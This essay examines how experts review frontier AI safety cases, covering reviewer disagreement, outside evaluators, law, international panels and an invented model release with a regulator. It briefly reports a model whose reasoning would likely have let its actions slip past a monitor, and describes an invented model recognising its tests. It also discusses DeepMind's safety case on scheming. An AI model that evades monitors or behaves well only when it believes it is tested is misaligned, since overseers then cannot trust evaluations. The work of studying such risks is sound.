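| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

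Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so before any filtering the researchers hardly agreed. Discussion increased agreement only when they were very confident afterwards. Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly, though the change is small enough to be due to chance. Discussion may bring two people closer to each other without bringing them closer to anyone else, as happened in the small study of AI and malware.

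The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from the other pair of researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Because the proposal pairs were chosen to be fairly clear cases, this figure is weak evidence about agreement on borderline ones.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

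agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. A developer who asked one researcher about an ordinary pair would then get the wrong verdict almost two times in five. The real figures could be better or worse, because researchers trained in the same places may make the same mistakes, and some pairs may have no right answer.

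Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing could resolve most of these disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment on the technique would settle. The rest were unclear or had other causes.

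The study does not show that safety researchers lack any shared standard. Its participants had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes of discussion, while METR spent weeks on one section of a risk report. They sometimes judged subjects outside their expertise. They were judging plans, and reviewers might agree more about finished work with results. Where the participants did agree, the study does not show that they were right, because nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. All ten came from two organisations, so a broader group might have agreed even less.

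### Employees, AI reviewers and outsiders

Some of the people best placed to doubt a developer's conclusions are its own employees. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Axios did not measure how common each view was, but its report shows that a company's published position can hide a serious internal dispute.

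California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations and specific, substantial dangers to the public. The developer must update the employee monthly and show the reports to its directors at least quarterly. This channel seems a poor fit for an engineer who only thinks that a survey with a 50% option cannot support a claim of very low risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process would suit that objection better. Anthropic has staff review its risk reports internally, and METR, but not the public, saw one of those reviews.

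Developers also use AI to check their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. After some earlier incidents, Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, more than any human team could read. Claude found no further cases as serious as the four already known. But Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

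AI reviewers also seem to lack the judgment this work needs. The best model in the TASTE study, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models may be better at checking an argument for gaps, but a developer should test that before counting a model's approval as a review.

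Nobody appears to have counted the people who are competent to review a developer's safety work and have no ties to a developer. The number may be small, because many specialists work for developers and those outside often depend on them for access to models, private documents or research funding. The TASTE study has three authors, two of whom work at Anthropic and one of whom was in its fellowship programme. METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that a reviewer who depends on a company for access can still object in public. The National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules would not settle how to treat such a reviewer, because they mainly concern money, whereas METR could lose permission to see the next report.

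### What the law requires

Few laws require outside review. California requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, and allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf.

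Developers who sign the voluntary code that accompanies the Act go further and agree to have qualified outside evaluators test such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. Qualified evaluators seem scarce, so developers could use the second exception often. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the United States Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence.

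No rule in force appears to specify what should happen if one outside evaluator approves a model and another objects. A developer could satisfy the European code by hiring both and releasing the model despite the objection, or by hiring only the one it expected to approve.

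## Applying the methods to a developer's safety case

A regulator that receives one favourable review and one objection still has to reach a decision. The example below shows the whole process for one release. The company, the regulator, the nine experts and all the figures are invented.

Larch, a developer, wants to sell access to a new model called Wren from 1 March. Wren can work on a customer's computers for hours without supervision. Without safeguards it can also break into well-defended networks, so Larch must argue that its two safeguards make Wren safe enough to release. Filters block requests for help with attacks, and a monitoring system suspends suspicious accounts. The regulator, which can refuse the release, appoints nine experts and gives them six weeks.

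### Fixing the claim

The claim that a model is "safe enough to release" is too vague to review. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a real safety case, which they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the six reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell how long the conclusion was supposed to hold, whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything.

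The nine experts therefore ask Larch to narrow its claim before they look at any evidence. The new version covers only cyberattacks, lasts six months, and applies only while customers use Wren through Larch's own service. A serious attack is one that causes over $100 million in damage. The regulator then decides that it will not allow a release if the experts' average probability that criminals will use Wren in such an attack is 1% or more. The panel leaves this limit to the regulator because how much risk to accept is a value judgment.

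The claim depends on four others, and the experts disagree about each of them in a different way.

| Sub-claim | Larch's evidence | What the experts dispute | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches misuse in time | Alerts in 188 of 200 staged attacks | Whether late alerts should count | Data |
| Filters stop criminals from getting serious help | 600 attempts to defeat them, all unsuccessful | Whether 600 attempts are enough | How much proof to require |
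| Wren does not attack outsiders on its own initiative | No attacks in 500 simulated tasks | Whether Wren behaved well because it recognised the tests | Method |
| The benefits outweigh the remaining risk | Customers' estimates of their savings | How to weigh savings against harm to other people | Values |

The panel settles the dispute about monitoring in an afternoon. Two experts read the logs and find that 14 of the 188 alerts arrived after the pretend thief had finished copying the data. The panel agrees to count only alerts that arrive in time, which leaves 174 out of 200, or 87%, and all nine members accept the new figure.

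The dispute about the filters takes longer. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95% confidence level). For 600 attempts, that is 0.5%. A criminal who tried 200 times at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 3,000 failures, the limit would fall to 0.1% and the criminal's chance to 18%. Five experts think 600 attempts are enough because monitoring would suspend most accounts long before the 200th try. The other four want 3,000. The experts still disagree, but Larch now knows that another 2,400 attempts would satisfy everyone if they all failed.

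More tests of the same kind would not resolve the dispute about Wren's own conduct. In 200 of the 500 simulated tasks, Wren wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it may have recognised other tests without saying so. Four experts therefore do not trust the clean result. They ask for new tasks copied closely from customers' real work, which Wren should find harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

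### Rating the evidence

The panel rates evidence and agreement separately, as the IPCC does. But no scientific field has studied Wren, so for agreement the panel reports how many of its own members accept each finding.

Barrett and colleagues did something similar with DeepMind's evidence, sorting it into five categories from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They chose not to publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They rated DeepMind's tests as moderate confirmation that Gemini did not reliably show expert-level stealth on those tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use. It is good practice to rate the narrow and wider claims separately, as the nine experts do with Wren's 500 simulated tasks.

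An argument can also fail because a step is missing, even when all its evidence is good. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a summary for decision-makers also rate the quality of the argument. In Wren's case, the missing step would be easy to overlook. Both safeguards are aimed at criminal customers, so neither bears much on what Wren does on its own initiative.

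### Looking for objections

A company that writes its own safety case will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Barrett and colleagues suggest dividing the work as a court does. The company's team makes the best argument it can, and others look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt part of it. The team looks for defeaters first, then colleagues who did not help build the case, then outsiders, and the team revises the argument after each round. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which an outside review found a risk of accidental launch.

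The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can supply counterexamples to a developer's reasoning. DeepMind had reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused severe harm though nobody was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These are strong counterexamples because a saboteur could presumably send a harmful change through the same channels and call it a mistake.

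The reviewers held DeepMind's document to the standard for a release decision, although it may have been only research. In that case, some of the gaps they found, such as the missing description of how Google would use the model, may matter less, but the counterexamples would still matter.

For Wren, each expert writes down the most likely way for the safeguards to fail before hearing from the others. Two of them describe the same scenario, which Larch had not tested. Criminals steal the account of a security company that is hired to attack its clients' networks, and the monitoring system does not flag their activity because it looks like the company's usual work.

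A panel with six weeks cannot follow up every objection. Once a company has dealt with any doubts about the logic of the argument, Barrett and colleagues would rank the rest with a score. In its simplest form it is

(probability that the doubt is justified + effect on confidence) / effort to investigate.

Adding the first two terms seems to be a mistake, because it can rank a trivial doubt above an important one. A doubt that is 90% likely to be justified but would change confidence by only 0.01 scores 0.91 before dividing by effort, while one that is 10% likely to be justified but would change confidence by 0.6 scores 0.7. Multiplying the terms gives 0.009 and 0.06, which puts the important doubt first.

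### Which risks get a number

The panel asks only for the probability that criminals use Wren in an attack causing over $100 million in damage. A named government agency with access to Larch's logs judges whether this has happened. The agency could miss a case, but the experts all answer the same question. After discussion, each expert privately gives two probabilities, one for a general release until 31 August and one for a limited release to 500 vetted businesses until 31 May.

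| Release | The nine answers (%) | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 2, 6, 8 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Limited | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.18% |

General release would pass if judged by the experts' median estimate but fail if judged by their average, so it matters that the regulator chose the average in advance. The limited release passes under any rule, because even the most worried experts put its risk at half the limit. Starting with a smaller release therefore means that the experts' disagreement about criminals doesn't affect whether the first step passes.

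The panel gives no probability that Wren will attack somebody on its own initiative. The experts disagree about which attacks would count, since a customer's careless instruction could start one. Many cases might also go undetected.

It would be tempting to give each sub-claim a probability and multiply them. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a published template for a cybersecurity safety case. The claim was that a company would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. It rested on seven components, such as the assumption that managers would follow the emergency plan under commercial pressure. To be 95% confident in the whole, if every part is equally sure and independent of the others, the company must be

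0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

confident in each part. With more ordinary made-up values, between 60% and 90%, the product was only about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. These came to 150%, so it gave no confidence at all.

Few experts could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in how managers will behave in a crisis. The parts are also not independent, because the same team and budget may support several of them, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. The study concludes that such figures are better for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe, which seems right. Larch could use them to decide which safeguard to improve first, but the regulator should not approve Wren solely because the product of the confidence figures exceeds some threshold.

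The same study tried replacing human experts with 50 simulated ones, all run on a small OpenAI model. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, their probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting website Metaculus. They then judged eight possible defeaters of the cybersecurity case and gave seven of them a 62–73% chance of being justified. Ten repeat runs gave similar results, but this doesn't show that the answers are correct, because fifty copies of one model share its errors. On the forecasting questions, the simulated experts tended to disagree more when their combined answer was wrong, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the same is true of human experts, that is another reason to publish the spread of their estimates.

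### The text the panel would publish

> *Advice to the regulator on Wren (invented example)*
>
> We advise the regulator to let Larch offer Wren to 500 vetted businesses from 1 March to 31 May, provided that a person approves everything Wren does outside a customer's own network. We advise against general release for now. Seven members support this advice and two dissent.
>
> Monitoring raised the alarm in time in 174 of 200 staged attacks. This is medium evidence, all of it from Larch. All nine members accept the figure.
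>
> Testers failed to defeat the filters in 600 attempts. This is medium evidence. Five members think it is enough for general release. Four want 3,000 attempts.
>
> Wren attacked nobody in 500 simulated tasks. This is medium evidence about how it behaves in tests. It is only limited evidence about how it behaves with customers, because Wren showed signs of recognising that 200 of the tasks were tests. Five members expect it to behave as well with customers. Four do not think anyone can tell yet. We give no probability that it will.
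>
> Our nine estimates of the chance of a serious criminal attack using Wren run from 0.2% to 8% for general release (average 2.1%) and from 0.02% to 0.5% for the limited release (average 0.18%). We list them all in an annex. The two highest come from members who expect criminals to steal trusted customers' accounts.
>
> This advice lapses on 31 August, or as soon as Larch changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.
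>
> *Dissent by Dr Okafor and Dr Lind.* We reject one assumption in this advice, that human approval will stop Wren from attacking outsiders. People who approve hundreds of actions a day stop reading them. If Wren attacks nobody in 300 realistic tasks that it shows no sign of recognising as tests, we will withdraw our objection. Until then, Larch should offer Wren only without internet access.
>
> *Reply by the majority.* We share the doubt about the tests. We think approval can work for three months, because Larch will limit each person to 50 approvals a day and insert fake requests to check that people are reading them.

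The regulator can act on the dissent without deciding who is right about Wren, for example by turning off internet access for customers who do not need it. It accepts the panel's advice and publishes it with a list of open items.

| Open item | Owner | Due | What general release requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren's own conduct | A testing institute chosen by the regulator | 30 April | No attacks in 300 realistic tasks that Wren shows no sign of recognising |
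| Filters | Larch's head of security, with outside testers | 30 April | 2,400 more attempts, all unsuccessful |
| Late alerts | Larch's head of monitoring | 15 May | Alerts in time in at least 190 of 200 new staged attacks |
| Stolen accounts | Larch's head of monitoring | 15 May | A test of this route, followed by new estimates averaging under 1% |
| Benefits and remaining risk | The regulator | 31 May | A published decision with reasons |

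If an owner misses a date, the limits on the release stay in place. If Wren attacks anyone in the new tasks, the limited release ends. Larch can limit or end the release because it runs Wren on its own computers. For a downloadable model, the panel would have needed all the answers before 1 March.

### Which methods would work today

The example gives the panel some things that real reviews often lack, above all a regulator with the power to refuse.

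| Method | What it needs | Does AI review have it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced panel | Able people on each side of the main disputes, with published interests | Partly; many specialists work for developers or depend on them for access | Usable with changes |
| Separate ratings of evidence and agreement | Results that reviewers can check, and specialists who have studied them | Some results, but few outsiders have studied any one model | Usable with changes |
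| A joint text that describes disputes | Time to write it and freedom to publish | Usually | Usable now |
| Line-by-line approval by governments | Governments with time to negotiate | No | Unsuitable |
| Signed dissent | Access to the evidence, and no veto for the developer | Sometimes, depending on the contract | Usable now |
| Staged release with open items | Reversible steps, and someone who can refuse the next one | Developers can release in stages, but few authorities can refuse | Usable with changes; unsuitable for downloadable models |
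| Experts' probabilities | A well-defined event | For some harms | Usable with changes |
| Weighting experts by their accuracy | Seed questions on the same subject | Not yet | Usable with changes |
| A full elicitation with three workshops | A question that will still matter in several years | Not for a single model | Unsuitable for a single model |

Most of the changes are modest. Review panels should report how many members accept a finding and who produced the evidence. They should ask for probabilities only of events that can be checked later. Weighting experts by accuracy would need a shared bank of seed questions. No panel could build one in six weeks, but several institutes could maintain one together. Staged release needs the biggest change, because a law or binding contract must give someone the power to refuse a release.

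Some methods can be shortened with much less loss than others. A dissent loses almost nothing, since Okafor and Lind wrote theirs in fewer than a hundred words. Separate ratings are already short. A list of open items takes a day to write, though the work it requires may take months. Joint drafting can be quick if members may describe a dispute instead of settling it.

A one-day elicitation has to omit more of the method. Experts can still write down private estimates, discuss them and revise them, which should reveal misunderstandings about the question. They will not have time for proper training or for testing rival models, so their ranges will probably be too narrow. The answers are still worth publishing individually, but a regulator should not treat a gap between 0.9% and 1.1% as meaningful.

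Choosing members is the hardest step to shorten. The National Academies allow 20 days for public comment alone, nearly half of the Wren panel's six weeks. A standing pool would solve this, because the public could comment on the candidates and their interests once a year, before anybody knew which model they would review.

Speed also affects the person who reads the report. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that hurried officials may receive AI-written safety documents that look coherent although nobody fully understands them. They propose that decision-makers show in writing that they can explain, question and revise the argument, and list what they do not understand and whether it matters. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and designed tests of a decision-maker's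 understanding, but have not yet given them to anyone. The list alone would take little effort. An official who wrote "I do not know how Larch decides that an alert is in time" would have found the problem with the 14 late alerts.

### Where AI differs from the older fields

AI reviews have few independent lines of evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. If *n* equally good tests have an average correlation of *r* with one another, together they are worth only about

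*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent tests. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two. This does not undermine separate ratings, but it means that a panel should not call the evidence robust just because a developer ran many similar tests. One test by another institute, with a different method, may be worth more than ten further tests by the developer.

There is also little accident data, and a cautious release will not produce much. The nine experts' figures for the limited release imply a 99.98% chance of three months without a serious attack if the most relaxed expert is right, and a 99.5% chance if the most worried experts are. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from three quiet months about who was right. Larch's open items rely instead on near misses, such as late alerts and attempts to defeat the filters, because these happen often enough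 to count. The shortage of accident data is also why the panel's probabilities for general release can only be rough.

Developers replace models within months, so long review methods won't finish in time. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in all, and that allowed only one round of comments. Nine experts working half-time for six weeks would supply about six person-months, so the Wren schedule is tight but possible. Open items can remain useful after a model is replaced if they carry over to the next one. When Larch announces Wren 2, the stolen-account problem should move to the new model's list unless Larch shows that it no longer applies. NuScale's boron problem carried over to the company's next reactor in much the same way.

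The developer holds most of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that, as in other industries, independent auditors see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Barrett and colleagues add that a developer should at least disclose that confidential evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. A panel could go further and rate evidence as limited if only the developer has seen it. Larch would then have to let someone outside the company see a test for its results to be rated higher.

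Access can also cause problems. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence US regulators receive in public comments, describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Larch could bury the late alerts in 10,000 pages of logs. Asking Larch to name the page that supports each sub-claim would help.

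Finally, there is no agreement on how much evidence is enough. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software require more checking where the risk is greater. Barrett and colleagues knew of no such standard for the most advanced AI, and of no standard way to judge confidence in a safety case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessors' results are hard to compare because they design their studies differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI companies' safety practices often depart from established risk management.

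This gap weakens the Wren review more than any other. The regulator chose the 1% limit arbitrarily, and that limit determined which release could go ahead. Another regulator might have chosen 3% and approved general release. The methods cannot show that 1% was the right number, but they can make such a choice visible and keep a developer from changing it after seeing the results.

### An IPCC for AI

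A standing international panel could supply some of the missing standards. Mustafa Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues proposed one in 2023 in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The group included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article on Suleyman's website, argues that politicians need impartial and timely assessments of what AI can do before they can regulate it.

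An opinion piece published by Fox News argued that no small group can grasp all the knowledge spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. This is a reasonable argument against letting an expert panel plan the industry, but a much weaker argument against asking a panel whether a certain kind of test works.

Speed and secrecy are harder to deal with. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out that peer review leaves out the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves, and that including more countries makes a report slower. They concluded that no single body could do everything, so they wanted the UN to run a slow process in which governments help to write the report, and a separate group of scientists to publish a faster report each year on the most advanced systems. The UN chose something closer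 to the second model. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how the UN panel reports annually, works independently of governments and has had to write its own rules. There are now two yearly surveys led by scientists, but no counterpart to the IPCC's negotiated summary.

Pouget and colleagues also mention a dissent in the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report from Ireland's representative, who thought the report's general tone "excessively negative". Like Austria's footnote on nuclear power, this objection is not about a specific finding that anyone could check.

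*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a way to involve governments without letting any one of them block a report. Experts would write the report and include every credible position. A council of 40 governments could then change the wording only by a two-thirds majority (27 votes), though any government could add a footnote of dissent. This would have avoided the deadlock that has held up the IPCC's timetable, but it would also have let 27 governments rewrite a scientific finding that the experts still believed. Allowing footnotes of dissent would therefore be safer than allowing votes on the wording.

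Others doubt that AI researchers agree on enough to make a consensus report worthwhile. Bommasani (2025) replies in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that consensus does not require agreement on everything. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, organise the work, but concedes that it depends heavily on industry money. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, suggests that a consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows.

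Even that would have helped the Wren panel. If a survey had found that nobody can yet reliably measure how often models recognise tests without writing that they have, the nine experts could have cited it instead of arguing the point again, and Larch would have known before it started that 500 clean simulations would not be enough. An international body is better suited to questions that come up with every model. It would be a poor judge of Wren itself, because Larch may have replaced Wren before the next annual report.

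### Quoting the dissent to dismiss the report

If Larch dislikes the limits on Wren, it could tell reporters that "the experts can't even agree" and that regulators should wait until they do. Other industries have done this. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), energy companies publicly stressed uncertainty about climate change while their internal evidence was conclusive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls the general approach a "Deny and Delay Playbook". A computer model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) suggests that the tobacco industry's version can in principle be very effective at misleading the public and policymakers.

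*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called demands for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott also notes that the comparison between tobacco and AI companies fails in one respect, because some AI company leaders openly warn about the dangers of their own products.

The best protection against exaggerated or invented doubts is to decide before the review what happens if a dispute stays open. In the Wren example the limits remain, so Larch gains nothing by exaggerating the doubt and has a reason to pay for the tests that would resolve it. If the release went ahead by default, every unanswered question would help Larch. But keeping the limits by default can be abused too, because a rival or a campaigner could keep inventing doubts to hold Wren back. Both tactics can be limited by requiring each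 dissent to name the disputed step and the evidence that would settle it, and by printing the number of members on each side. Okafor and Lind doubted one condition of a limited release, so their statement doesn't support a claim that nobody knows anything about Wren.

A panel cannot stop a company from quoting it selectively, but it can put the count, the dissent and the majority's reply on the same page. The regulator can then require Larch, as a condition of release, to link to that page whenever it cites the review.

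### Choosing reviewers who agree

A developer that picks its own reviewers can get a favourable answer without bribing or pressing anyone. If each of five honest reviewers has a 40% chance of approving a model, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%.

The developer then publishes that review and leaves the others unpublished. It could get nearly the same result by hiring one reviewer whose opinions it already knows.

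Two rules would remove most of this advantage. Someone other than the developer should appoint the reviewers, even if the developer pays them. The developer should also register every outside review publicly before it starts, so that people notice if it is never published. METR's practice of announcing reviews while they were under way had a similar effect. A developer should be able to object to a reviewer who works for a competitor, but not to one who has criticised it.

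Appointment by a public body does not guarantee independence. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's forty experts work mainly for US technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel also had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Morse and colleagues would bar people with current industry ties from the main committee but allow up to three in each working group of 15 to 20. The same proportion on a panel of nine would be one or two members, and their interests would be printed beside their names.

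The regulator should also avoid choosing only critics, because that could make a sound safety case look weak. For Wren, it might look for at least two people who have publicly defended filters and monitoring as safeguards and two who have publicly doubted them. If all nine then agreed, their agreement would be useful evidence about whether the safety case is sound.
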